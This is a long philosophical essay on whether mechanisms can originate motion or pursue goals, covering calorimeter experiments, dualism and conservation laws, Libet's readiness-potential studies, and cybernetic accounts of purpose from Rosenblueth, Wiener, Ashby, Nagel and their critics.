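The reliable way to identify a trigger is to compare the energy that comes in through the input with the energy that goes out, because not all triggers behave in this all-or-nothing way. An amplifier's output, for example, rises and falls with its input, yet nearly all the energy in the loudspeaker comes from the mains.

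By that test, human movement depends on triggers. When a nerve impulse reaches a thigh muscle, it sets off chemical changes that release energy the muscle already holds from food, rather than pushing the leg itself. The engineer's decision to pull a lever likewise supplies almost none of the energy her arm uses to pull it. In this respect, her decision is to her arm what the coil is to the heater.

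In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts argued that energy didn't matter for understanding self-correcting circuits in machines and animals, because what went round the circuit was information.

### Active and passive behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour as active or passive according to where its energy comes from. Behaviour is active when the object itself is the source of the output energy in a particular reaction. The object may have got that energy from outside earlier, as long as the present input doesn't directly power the output. Behaviour is passive when all the output energy comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws a stone. They also counted behaviour as passive when the object controls energy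 that stays outside it throughout, and gave the example of a soaring bird, which rides on moving air.

By this definition, the lever is passive, and the wind-up car is active as soon as the child lets go. If premise 1 means that all of a mechanism's output energy comes from whatever is acting on it at that moment, the car is a counterexample.

Whether something is active in this sense has little to do with whether it wants anything. A firework is active, while a gull soaring behind a fishing boat is passive, although it presumably wants the fish. The classification also depends on where one draws the object's boundary. The light-seeking cart is active when it carries a battery. If it draws power through a cable from the wall instead, the energy comes from outside and the cart arguably becomes passive, though it still turns towards the lamp.

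The gull is also a problem for Rosenblueth and colleagues, because they divided only active behaviour into purposeful and random. A gull that steers towards a fish without flapping could not count as purposeful. They did say that behaviour could be classified in many other ways, and the problem disappears if one treats the source of the energy and the purpose as separate questions.

They described human action in terms of triggers as well. When we decide to drink from a glass, they wrote, "we merely trip the purpose", and the movement follows automatically, without our ordering particular muscles to contract by particular amounts. They thought this was why physiologists had failed to reproduce voluntary action by stimulating the motor areas of the brain, since the electrode tripped the output pathways without tripping a purpose. This claim is about what sets off a movement, and it leaves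 open whether the person has any energy that didn't come from elsewhere.

### Dogs and people in calorimeters

If living things create energy, they should give off more than they get from food. Physiologists tested this with calorimeters, which are chambers for measuring heat.

For a long time, experiments seemed to show that animals gave off more heat than their respiration could explain. In the eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace kept a guinea pig in a chamber surrounded by ice for ten hours, and its heat melted 13 ounces of ice. They calculated from the carbon dioxide it breathed out in a separate experiment that burning the same amount of carbon would have melted only about 10.4 ounces. Lavoisier knew of several errors that might explain the gap, such as the animal cooling down in the chamber and moisture from its breath mixing with the melted ice. In the 1820s,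 César Despretz could account for only 74 to 90 per cent of the heat his animals gave off, and he attributed the rest to nutrition, friction and the movement of the blood. Pierre Louis Dulong also found a gap and concluded that animals must have some other source of heat.

The German physiologist Max Rubner told this history in his 1894 paper *Die Quelle der thierischen Wärme* ("The source of animal heat"), which also reported 45 days of measurements on dogs. The American nutrition scientist Lusk describes the experiment's design in *The Elements of the Science of Nutrition*. A dog lived inside a calorimeter connected to an apparatus that analysed its breathing, so Rubner could measure the heat the dog gave off and calculate how much its body should have produced.

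To calculate how much heat a dog released, Rubner used the nitrogen in its waste to work out how much protein it had broken down, and the remaining carbon to work out how much fat. He then multiplied each amount by the heat it yields. On 25 August 1889, for instance, a dog weighing about 4.8 kilograms ate 80 grams of meat and 30 grams of fat. Rubner calculated that its body had released 302.7 kilocalories. He measured 303.0, of which 232.4 went into the calorimeter, 13.5 warmed the air passing through, and 57.1 left in water vapour.

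Few of the results were quite so close. In one two-day series without food, the measured heat was 3.15 per cent below the calculated heat, and in one series on meat it was 1.2 per cent above. Rubner reported that the measured heat averaged 0.47 per cent less than the calculated heat across seven series of different lengths. Adding up the heat for all 45 days instead gives a difference of about 0.3 per cent. In either case the dogs gave out slightly less heat than their fuel could supply, so there was no surplus heat to explain.

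Rubner didn't think the experiment could disprove the conservation of energy. He wrote that a mismatch would only have shown that physiologists couldn't yet control animal processes well enough. Someone with this attitude might keep adjusting his methods until the figures matched, so other people's measurements are useful.

In the United States, the chemist Wilbur Atwater built a chamber for people, which the New England Historical Society describes as four feet by eight. *A New Respiration Calorimeter and Experiments on the Conservation of Energy*, by Atwater and Rosa, describes how they first checked it with nobody inside. They ran a known electric current through a known resistance, which produces a calculable amount of heat, and then burned alcohol in the chamber. This tested the instrument on heat whose source nobody disputed.

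Atwater later worked with Francis Benedict. According to Katch, in *Francis Gano Benedict*, they carried out more than 500 experiments on rest, exercise and diet over 12 years. *The science of life*, an illustrated survey of biology, gives Atwater's figures for a man who spent nineteen 24-hour periods in a calorimeter. He gave out an average of 2,682 kilocalories a day, and burning his food would have yielded 2,688. The match was less close in a run described in *The Balance Of Nutrition*, where the measured output was 2,113 kilocalories and the estimate was 2,088, a difference of 1.2 per cent.

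These experiments are strong evidence that people get their energy from food, as a heater gets its energy from electricity, but much weaker evidence that a mind never adds any. The gap of six kilocalories a day in Atwater's figures is small for a calorimeter measurement, but it is about 25,000 joules, enough to lift a 70-kilogram man 36 metres. A mind that worked as a trigger would need to add far less, too little for any calorimeter of the time to detect.

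### Whether a mind could push on a brain

Interactionist dualists hold that an immaterial mind and a body act on each other. Critics have objected since the 1690s that this would break the conservation laws. One reply, which goes back to Descartes's physics, is that the mind changes the direction of matter but not its speed, and so adds no motion.

Gottfried Leibniz answered that direction matters too. Momentum is mass multiplied by velocity, and velocity includes direction. Suppose a two-kilogram ball rolls north at three metres per second and something turns it east at the same speed. Its kinetic energy stays at nine joules, but its six units of momentum now point east instead of north. If a wall deflects the ball, the wall and the earth absorb the change in momentum, but an immaterial mind has no mass with which to absorb it. Leibniz concluded that souls and bodies don't act on each other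 but only stay coordinated, an arrangement he called pre-established harmony.

Broad thought energy conservation was irrelevant to whether minds can cause motion, since a mind could change how energy is distributed without changing the total. The philosopher of physics Brian Pitts thinks Broad was wrong. In *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind* (2019), he explains that energy conservation in modern physics applies to every place separately, so the energy in a region can change only if some flows across the boundary. If energy vanished from one part of a brain and appeared in another without crossing the space between, the total would be the same, but conservation would fail in both places.

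Pitts nevertheless thinks that the usual objection to dualism fails. He sets it out like this:

1. Dualism implies that energy is not conserved.
2. Energy is conserved.
3. Therefore dualism is false.

He accepts the first step, but the second has a problem because conservation is conditional. Energy is conserved if the laws governing a system are the same at all times, and momentum is conserved if they are the same in all places. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that the converse is also true. If an immaterial mind acted on one brain at certain moments, what happens there would depend on the time and place, so energy and momentum would not be conserved there and then.

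Pitts gives the example of an object in a gravitational field whose strength can vary. If a one-kilogram weight rests on a shelf ten metres up and gravity strengthens from 9.8 to 9.9 newtons per kilogram, the weight gains one joule of potential energy although nobody has lifted it. In this picture, a mind would affect matter from outside, as the changing gravity does, without having any energy of its own.

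The same idea has a general form. Let ρ be the density of energy at a point and J its flow. With no outside influence,

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = 0,

which means that the energy at a place falls exactly as fast as it flows away. With an outside influence, the zero becomes a term for whatever the influence adds. This term could be tiny and confined to a few brains, which is why Pitts doesn't share the fear that physics and chemistry would collapse if dualism were true.

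Step 2 therefore assumes what the critic wants to prove, unless somebody has examined brains. Steam engines are irrelevant, and so are stomachs and elbows, which Descartes himself would have expected to obey the ordinary laws. Calorimeter measurements include the brain, but only as a small part of the total.

Pitts isn't defending dualism, and he thinks there are better objections to it. One comes from neuroscience. He quotes a 1999 analysis in which Wilson found that even the smallest disturbances that could make a nerve cell fire, such as opening the channels that let sodium through its membrane, are larger than quantum uncertainty would allow. A mind therefore couldn't act in this way without breaking physical laws. This doesn't show that no such violation happens, only that quantum uncertainty couldn't hide it. Pitts's other objection uses Einstein's general theory of relativity. In the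 simplest case, the equations allow an outside influence only if it is the same everywhere and at all times, which a human mind isn't. He adds that the simplest case may not be typical.

So conservation laws alone don't prove that minds never push on matter. But a defender of premise 3 who relies on such pushes needs evidence that they occur, and the fact that the laws hold only under a certain condition isn't such evidence.

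### Chisholm's unmoved movers

Some philosophers think people differ from machines in the kind of cause they are, though they don't claim that people create energy. Roderick Chisholm defended a strong version of this view in *Human Freedom and the Self*, a 1964 lecture. He considered a man who shoots another. If the man's beliefs and desires made him shoot, and he wasn't responsible for having them, he couldn't have done otherwise. If nothing caused the shooting, it merely happened, and he isn't responsible for it either. Chisholm concluded that the man himself must be the cause, rather than any event inside him.

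Chisholm contrasted agent causation, in which a person causes an event, with ordinary causation, in which one event causes another. He used Aristotle's example of a man whose hand moves a staff that moves a stone. Muscles move the hand, and events in the brain set off the muscles. Chisholm held that each of us, when we act, is "a prime mover unmoved". In his view, the man causes at least one of these brain events, although he probably knows nothing about it, and nothing causes him to cause it.

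Critics asked how the man causing the brain event differs from the event simply happening. Chisholm replied that the only difference is that the man caused it. He thought ordinary causation faced the same puzzle, because it is just as hard to say what "A caused B" adds to "A happened and then B happened". The comparison is only partly fair, because with ordinary causes we can often vary A and see whether B changes. If the cause is the man himself, and not any state he is in, it is unclear what we could vary.

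Broad had raised a problem about timing in a lecture thirty years earlier. A man exists all afternoon, so his existence can't explain why the brain event happened at four minutes past three. If something changed in him just then, that change, which is an event, looks like the real cause. A defender can say that the man exercised his power at that moment, but this only restates what we wanted to explain.

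The medieval philosopher Duns Scotus claimed that the will can determine itself, and Rota uses this claim to challenge the principle that whatever changes is changed by something else. Feser replies that the will, the soul or the whole agent makes a choice actual, rather than the choice itself, and that each of these is already actual before the choice. His reply preserves the principle by letting a thing's own existing state account for a change in it. But a coiled spring's tension is also actual before the toy car moves. If Feser answers that somebody had to coil the spring, he will also have to ask what gave the agent its present state.

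Chisholm argues from moral responsibility. His argument gives a reason to believe in agent causation to someone who is sure that people are responsible and that responsibility requires this kind of origin. Hobbes and many later philosophers have denied that responsibility requires it. Chisholm's view, like Reid's, doesn't support premise 4, because he thinks a person's desires don't settle what they will do.

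### Spinoza's stone

Baruch Spinoza thought that our feeling of starting our own movements was worthless as evidence that we do. In a letter of 1674, now numbered 58, he imagined a stone that keeps moving after something has pushed it. The stone can think, and knows that it is striving to keep moving, but it is unaware of the push. Spinoza said that it would believe itself free, and would think it kept moving only because it wanted to. He thought people were in the same position. A baby believes that it freely wants milk, and a drunk man believes that he freely says things he will later wish he hadn't.

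The example shows that a being could have this feeling and be wrong, but not that people are wrong. People do differ from the stone, since a runner who sees a cliff ahead can stop. But stopping shows that she can respond to what she sees, and that response may have causes just as the stone's flight does.

Spinoza's story also counts against premise 4, apart from any question about freedom. He describes the stone as striving to keep moving and conscious of striving. If that is enough for wanting to keep moving, the stone wants something even though it didn't start its own motion. Anyone who denies that the stone wants anything needs a reason other than the fact that something pushed it.

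### Libet's clock

In 1983 the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and colleagues tried to time the start of a voluntary movement. Participants watched a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. They flexed a wrist or fingers whenever they felt like it, and afterwards reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that appears before voluntary movements when researchers average many recordings.

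When the participants hadn't planned ahead, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but they reported the urge to move only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain starts preparing the movement before the person is aware of deciding to make it, although he thought the person could still cancel it. If he was right, the conscious decision isn't the first event in the series that leads to the movement.

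The result depends partly on how well people can time an urge against a moving spot, which many critics have doubted. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues questioned what the readiness potential is. They suggested that, when nothing in particular prompts a person to move, activity in the brain drifts up and down at random, and the movement begins when it happens to reach a threshold. In their model, the activity x changes over each short interval Δt by

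(I − kx)Δt + random noise,

where I is a weak, steady push towards moving, because the participants know they should move at some point, and k makes the activity leak away.

If the model is correct, the slow rise could result largely from averaging. Suppose someone collects records of a river that rises and falls at random, lines them up at the moments it overflowed, and averages the hours beforehand. The average will climb smoothly towards the flood, because the river was usually already high just before it overflowed. It doesn't follow that the flood was under way when the average began to climb.

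Schurger and colleagues tested this by sometimes interrupting participants with a click and asking them to move as fast as they could when they heard it. The model predicts that people will respond fastest when their activity already happens to be near the threshold. The fastest responses did follow a slow change in voltage that looked like a readiness potential and began before the click. The click came at unpredictable times, so participants couldn't have been preparing for it.

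Averaging may not explain everything that happens before a movement. In 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded from individual nerve cells in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. From a few hundred cells, they could predict with more than 80 per cent accuracy that a person was about to decide to move, 700 milliseconds before the time the person later reported deciding. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues found that people could often cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun, until about 200 milliseconds before the movement. That makes it hard to treat the start of the readiness potential as a final decision.

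The readiness potential also seems to depend on what people are deciding. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues asked participants to choose between charities. In some trials the choice affected how much money each charity might get, and in others it made no difference. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent, or much weaker, before the ones that mattered. We may therefore learn little about how an engineer decides what to build from experiments in which people flex a wrist for no reason.

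The evidence from Libet's experiment that conscious decisions come too late to matter is weaker than it first seemed. But Schurger's model doesn't support premise 3 either. In the model, a movement begins when a weak steady influence and some noise together push neural activity past a threshold. The trigger is inside the person's nervous system, and nothing in the model is an unmoved mover.

### Two senses of starting a motion

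Suppose that originating a motion means starting it without any earlier event or state causing it, and that starting it is up to the person who does so. Nobody has shown that people do this, though the evidence doesn't rule it out, because calorimeters are too coarse and the brain experiments cover only a narrow range of movements. If premise 4 is true under this definition, wanting requires origination, and we don't know whether the engineer has ever wanted anything. That is hard to believe, since people knew they were hungry long before anyone had a theory of agent causation.

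In a weaker sense, a thing originates a motion if it powers the motion from its own store of energy. People do this, and so do wind-up cars and battery-powered carts. In this sense, premise 4 would imply that a wind-up car wants to go forwards, which is also hard to believe.

A defender might propose a definition in between, on which originating a motion means releasing one's own energy by a conscious decision. The engineer would then originate motion and the car would not. But only consciousness would separate them, as with the householder and her thermostat, so the defender would need an argument that wanting requires consciousness.

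The wind-up car does lack a way of detecting that it has stopped getting anywhere, which is a separate matter from its energy supply. If it runs into a chair leg, its wheels keep turning against the wood until the spring runs down.

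## How a mechanism can steer towards an end

To get past a chair leg, a wind-up toy car would have to respond to being stuck, much as a thermostat responds to a cold room through negative feedback. A stronger spring would only press the car harder against the wood.

### Feedback in a car and a heated room

*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a book chapter about the control theorist William Powers, explains how cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed. A sensor measures how fast the wheels are turning. A comparator subtracts the measured speed from the reference value, which the driver has set at, say, 65 miles per hour. The difference adjusts the throttle. If the car is doing 70, the difference is minus 5, so the engine gets less fuel and the car slows. If the car starts up a hill and drops to 60, the difference is plus 5, so the engine gets more fuel.

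Cruise control measures only speed, so it corrects in the same way for a hill, a headwind, a heavy trailer or a fouled spark plug, all of which change the speed. In Powers's theory, a control system controls what it senses, not what it does. A driver using cruise control can predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel it will use, since the fuel has to vary to keep the speed steady. If the speedometer reads five miles per hour too low, a car set to 65 will settle at 70.

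The thermostat described earlier switches its heater fully on or off. The arithmetic is easier for a heater whose power rises gradually as the room gets colder. Suppose that a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, and that the heater gives out 900 watts for every degree by which the room is below 20. If T is the room's temperature and O is the temperature outside, the room stops warming or cooling when

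900(20 − T) = 100(T − O), which gives T = 18 + O/10.

When it is 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 18 and the heater gives out 1,800 watts. If the temperature outside falls to minus 10, the room starts to lose more heat than it gets. As the room cools, the heater's power rises until, at 17 degrees, it matches the heat loss of 2,700 watts. A heater with a fixed output of 1,800 watts would also keep the room at 18 when it is 0 outside, but the room would fall to 8 when it is minus 10 outside.

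On the milder day the two heaters supply the same power and the room is equally warm. A more powerful fixed heater wouldn't keep the room near 18 on both days. With a fixed 2,700-watt heater, the room would be at 17 on the cold day but at 27 on the milder one. To keep the room near 18 on both days, the power has to depend on the room's temperature. But if the first heater can't exceed 4,000 watts, it reaches that limit when the temperature outside is about minus 24, and the room then cools by one degree for every further degree the temperature outside drops.

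The room never reaches 20, because at 20 the heater would be off. A stronger response brings it closer. With 9,900 watts per degree instead of 900, the room would settle at 19.8 and 19.7. But a strong response can make the error grow if the correction comes late. Suppose a controller measures an error, waits, and then corrects in proportion to it. If it corrects by half the error, an error of 10 degrees becomes 5 and then 2.5. If it corrects by two and a half times the error, 10 becomes minus 15 and then 22.5, so the room swings between hotter and colder extremes.

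### Purpose in the 1943 paper

Norbert Wiener came to feedback through war work. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* describes how he and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state and an intended one. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth applied this idea to both machines and animals.

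Rosenblueth and colleagues called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

They denied that all machines are purposeful in this sense. A roulette wheel is designed precisely so that its behaviour has no purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose, but they saw no specific final condition towards which it moves. Someone can aim a gun at a target or fire it at random, so reaching a target isn't part of how the gun itself works. But they considered a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful, because signals from the target change its course.

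"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses "teleological" only for behaviour controlled by the remaining error, meaning the difference between the present state and the goal. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but doesn't qualify, because it is over too quickly for signals from the frog to alter it. The paper isn't quite consistent, since it also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback. It seems to mean that the snake needs some signal from the frog before it strikes. That signal aims the strike but doesn't correct it, so a thing can reach a goal without feedback if its first aim is good and the target stays put.

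Feedback can also fail. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) describes a machine that follows a moving light, turns too far, gets a stronger signal to turn back, and then overshoots by even more. It compares this machine with patients whose cerebellum, a part at the back of the brain, is damaged. These patients show no obvious trouble at rest, but when one lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it approaches the mouth, and the water spills. The paper suggests that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement. The resemblance is some evidence that human movement relies on feedback, although similar failures can have different causes.

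Some feedback systems also predict. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba apparently just follows whatever it is reacting to.

The signal arriving now moves the torpedo's rudder, so no later event has to cause the steering. If the ship sinks before the torpedo gets there, the torpedo will still have steered towards it. Many scientists had distrusted talk of purposes because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. Since the torpedo's steering doesn't require this, Rosenblueth and colleagues could hold that a system can be both teleological and fully determined by earlier causes.

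### Tortoises that found the light

In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small battery-powered robots that he called tortoises and later discussed in *The Living Brain* (1953). Each had three wheels. One motor drove the front wheel and another steered it. A photocell turned with the steering column, so it always faced the same way as the front wheel. The shell hung loosely and closed a switch when it bumped into something.

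In the dark the steering motor kept turning, so the tortoise moved in loops while the photocell scanned the room. When the photocell picked up a moderate light, the steering stopped and the tortoise headed roughly towards it. Close to a lamp, the light was strong enough to restart the steering, and the tortoise turned away. It therefore tended to wander near a lamp without running into it. With two lamps in the room, it would visit one and then the other. When it bumped into something, it alternately turned and pushed until it got free.

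The tortoise could therefore get past a chair leg. Walter had decided how the photocell and the switch would affect the motors, but he hadn't planned a route.

As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive to light. Bright light then no longer turned the tortoise away, so it could drive into a lit hutch that contained a charger. The tortoise could not detect the charger, and an equally bright hutch without one should have attracted it just as well, though an onlooker might say that it was hungry and went home to eat.

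### Ashby's homeostat

In a tortoise or a cruise control, somebody has connected the parts so that the response reduces the error. The psychiatrist Ross Ashby wanted to know how a nervous system could get the direction of its response right without anyone arranging this beforehand. His example was a student using a compound microscope, which reverses the image. If an object appears too far to the right, the student has to push the slide further to the right to centre it. Beginners get this wrong, but after a few days they do it easily.

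In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) described a machine called the homeostat that solves a simple version of this problem. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. When a magnet turns away from its central position, its unit sends out a current in proportion to how far the magnet has turned. The current passes through coils in the other three units and turns their magnets. Each connection between units has one setting for the direction of this effect and another for its strength. With some settings, the magnets come to rest in the centre and return there if someone pushes one aside. With others, a small push grows until the magnets swing far from the centre.

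Ashby then added a stepping switch with 25 positions to each unit. Each position gives a different setting, with values he took from a table of random numbers. The four switches allow 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When a magnet turns about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch steps from one position to the next until the magnet comes back.

In one test he fed a single unit's output back into itself. When he pushed the magnet, it returned to the centre. Then he reversed the connection, so that any movement away from the centre reinforced itself. The magnet swung past the limit, the switch moved on one position, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

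In another test Ashby joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre, so that they had to move together. Nobody had thought of this complication when building the machine, but the machine reached settings that kept it stable with the fibre on. When he lifted the fibre off, the machine became unstable, so the new settings had depended on the fibre.

Ashby compared the homeostat with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an automatic pilot to the wing flaps the wrong way round, it keeps increasing any small roll. A homeostat in its place would also start by increasing the roll, but would then change its settings until one of them levelled the plane. Ashby thought one could "safely" connect such a pilot at random. That seems optimistic, because each wrong setting makes the roll worse, and the plane could roll too far before the homeostat reaches a setting that works. Random trials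 also become impractical when many settings have to be right at once. If each of 100 switches had an independent one-in-two chance of being right, finding the correct combination would take about 10³⁰ tries on average.

Still, the homeostat shows that a designer doesn't have to specify which response will correct an error. Ashby chose the position to which the magnets return and the limit that triggers a search for new settings. The settings came from a random table, and what happened to the machine determined which ones it kept.

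### Persistence and plasticity

Several philosophers tried to say what torpedoes, thermostats and animals have in common. The survey *Teleology* traces two tests, plasticity and persistence, to work in the 1940s and 1950s, including books by Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) and Richard Braithwaite (1953). Ernest Nagel developed these ideas further in 1961. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the same goal by different routes or from different starting points. Braithwaite also counted different surroundings as different starting points. Behaviour is persistent if it adjusts to obstacles so that it still leads towards the goal.

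Both tests avoid circularity because an observer can apply them from outside. If the observer had to know what each part was for before identifying the goal, and had to know the goal before saying what each part was for, they could never begin.

Nagel made the idea more exact. In his account, parts A, B and C of a system together determine whether it is in some state G. He called a change in A a primary variation if it would take the system out of G were B and C to stay the same. The system is directed towards G if B and C then change so that it stays in G or heads back towards it. One of his examples is the blood of mammals, which stays at about 90 per cent water. If an animal drinks a lot, its kidneys remove more water from the blood and its muscles release less into it. After it sweats, its kidneys remove less and its muscles release more.

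Nagel and Braithwaite thought that systems could be more or less directed, depending on how wide a range of changes they can deal with. We can measure this range for the heater. Let G be any room temperature between 16 and 19. The heater with feedback keeps the room in G when the outside temperature is between minus 20 and 10, a span of 30 degrees. The fixed 1,800-watt heater does so only between minus 2 and 1, a span of three degrees. The choice of 16 to 19 is arbitrary, and a different choice would change both spans, but the span with feedback would still be ten times the span without it.

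### Whether the definition is too wide

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) attacked nearly every part of the 1943 account. That account had defined behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. Taylor pointed out that, by this definition, a still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. He also observed that a correlation between two things ordinarily means only that they are mutually related in some way.

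Read that way, the definition would make almost any outcome a goal. A firework that burns its own powder and comes down in a pond has reached a definite position in relation to the pond, so the pond could be its goal.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same October issue of Philosophy of Science (1950). They argued that an observer could test a supposed goal by seeing how the behaviour changes in different situations. A homing torpedo changes course if someone moves its target, but the firework would still have come down where it did if the pond had been somewhere else. This seems a good answer, but it improves the 1943 definition more than it defends it, because it relies on how the object would behave in other conditions, which that definition didn't mention.

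Taylor also suspected that people can't identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. But whether a torpedo turns when a ship does doesn't depend on the engineers' purposes, even though they test torpedoes with ships because they care about ships.

Taylor explained purpose in terms of an agent's beliefs and desires, after a complaint that he had offered no account of his own. He used "belief" broadly enough to say that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if the man had never thought about it. If having a goal requires beliefs and desires, then a torpedo without them has no goal, however well it steers. But that is partly a decision about how to use the word "goal", and the torpedo still behaves differently from the firework whichever way the word is used.

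Taylor accepted the idea of feedback. As Wimsatt (1970) observed in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, critics such as Taylor mostly objected to judging purpose from outward behaviour and to using the word "teleological". Both sides took the idea of feedback more or less for granted, though it is less clear than they assumed. Taylor thought one could equally well describe negative feedback as an object's behaviour having effects that oppose it, a description that leaves out any goal. For example, a skydiver's fall creates air resistance, which opposes the fall and brings her to a steady speed, but nothing compares her speed with a reference value.

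### Missing objects and competing ends

Israel Scheffler raised two further problems in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). One is that the 1943 definition relates the behaving object to some other object, such as a ship, but animals and people often look for things that aren't there. If a cat waits at an empty mousehole, there is no mouse for it to reach or receive signals from, yet it seems right to say the cat is trying to catch one.

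A defender of the persistence test can reply that the cat would pounce if a mouse did come out, and would change direction if the mouse did. Similarly, a torpedo in an empty sea is looking for ships if it would turn towards one that came within range. This reply works well enough when the missing thing could have been there, but it doesn't help with somebody who spends years looking for a fraction exactly equal to the square root of two. No such fraction is possible, so the search could not succeed in any situation.

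*Teleology* treats failure to reach a goal as the most serious difficulty for feedback accounts, and proposes that goal-directed systems have powers that are themselves directed towards ends. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, so a power can perhaps be directed towards something that never happens. But a glass doesn't have the goal of breaking, and it doesn't look for another way to break if someone wraps it in a towel. Powers may explain how a thing can be directed towards something that never happens, but we still need persistence, or something like it, to distinguish the cat from the glass.

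Scheffler's other problem was that the same behaviour usually fits several ends. A torpedo that homes in on the noise of a ship's propellers gets closer to the noise, the ship and the ship's cook, and any of these could be its goal. Changing the situation rules some of them out. If the cook goes ashore, the torpedo still heads for the ship. If the ship tows something noisier than its propellers, the torpedo may head for that instead, as torpedoes did when ships towed noisemakers in the Second World War. So the torpedo steers towards the noise, and hitting the ship is the navy's goal.

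Some descriptions, however, always apply together. A heater that keeps the air in a room at 18 degrees also keeps the average energy of motion of the air's molecules at a certain level, because that is what the air's temperature is. Either description will do for the heater, but the choice can matter for a person, who may want to meet the new mayor but not the man who dented her car, without knowing that they are the same person. The persistence test alone doesn't capture this difference between heaters and people.

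### Clocks and planets

The 1943 paper said that a clock has no final condition towards which it moves. The philosopher Hans Jonas replied that it does, because a clock eventually runs down. By the paper's definition, running down would be its goal. The clock even passes the test of plasticity, since it stops whether someone winds it fully or halfway. The term "final condition" describes a stopped clock better than a heater, which may keep correcting the temperature all winter.

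Jonas was right about the wording, but his objection doesn't work against the narrower idea of behaviour that depends on the remaining error. Nothing in a clock measures how far it has to go before it runs down, so if someone winds it again at noon, it doesn't speed up to stop on time.

Jonas also compared a torpedo steered by a signal with a planet pulled by the sun. Each follows a path that depends on where something else is. If the sun were somewhere else, the planet would curve towards that place instead. So a path that depends on another object isn't enough to make that object a goal.

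The torpedo differs from the planet in two ways. It returns to its course after a wave knocks it sideways, whereas a planet pulled into a new orbit by a passing star would stay in that orbit. The torpedo also turns under its own power. The sun's gravity supplies the force that bends the planet's path, and no rearrangement of the planet would make the sun repel it. The sound from a ship is far too weak to push a torpedo round and only affects how the torpedo's own motor moves its rudder. An engineer can therefore swap two wires and make the torpedo turn away from the noise, just as Braitenberg's cart turns away from the lamp when its wires are uncrossed.

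Jonas would not have called this purpose. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), he thought that cybernetics had failed to explain purpose scientifically, and that our grounds for believing in purposes lie in lived experience. He also held that the torpedo's purpose belongs to the people who use it. The two differences show that steering by a signal is a different process from being pulled, but a torpedo could steer this way without experiencing anything.

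### The marble in the bowl

A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom. It does this from any side and after any push that doesn't send it over the rim, so it seems both plastic and persistent. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem, because almost anything that settles into a steady state passes both tests.

The fixed heater also passes these tests to some extent. If someone opens a window for a minute and the room cools to 10 degrees, the room then loses only 1,000 watts while the heater supplies 1,800, so it warms back up to 18 degrees.

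Nagel didn't want to say that the marble has a goal, since nearly everything would then have one and the word would be useless. *Teleology* asks why we shouldn't say that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree. The word could then still distinguish a marble from a homing missile. But the marble's degree of goal-directedness isn't clearly low, because a deep bowl brings it back from a wide range of pushes, perhaps more reliably than a poor missile finds its target.

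Nagel proposed instead that the variables controlling a goal-directed system have to be independent of one another. In the bowl, the marble's position fixes the force that pushes it back, so the two are not independent. James Watt's governor for steam engines meets the condition. It has two heavy balls on hinged arms, which spin as the engine runs. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms in any position. Nagel took this to show that no law of nature by itself links the engine's speed to the arms' position, and that the link comes from how people have put the machine together.

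Bedau replies that if the bowl is smashed, the marble's position no longer produces a force towards the old resting place, so that link also depended on how the parts were arranged. He tests other versions of Nagel's condition in the same way. If a system needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity acts on it while the temperature changes its length. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. If the two restoring processes also have to be coordinated, the condition excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the water in the blood. And if the connection between disturbance and correction has to be complicated, one can hang the pendulum from a balloon and make its length depend on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge, which still doesn't give it a goal.

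Bedau concludes that the marble lacks value. Its return to the bottom of the bowl needn't benefit anything, while a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker and a governor benefits the people using the engine. Bedau thinks that if an animal had a marble and bowl as an organ of balance, the marble's movements would be part of a goal-directed system, although it would roll exactly as before.

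Bedau's account explains why an organ of balance has a purpose, but it explains steering less convincingly. Suppose everyone leaves a house for good, and the heater keeps the rooms at 18 degrees for another month. The heater now benefits nobody, but it responds to cold nights exactly as it did before. Bedau could say that it still has a goal because people installed it for their own benefit. That would make its goal depend on whose purposes it serves, which doesn't explain how it keeps the temperature steady.

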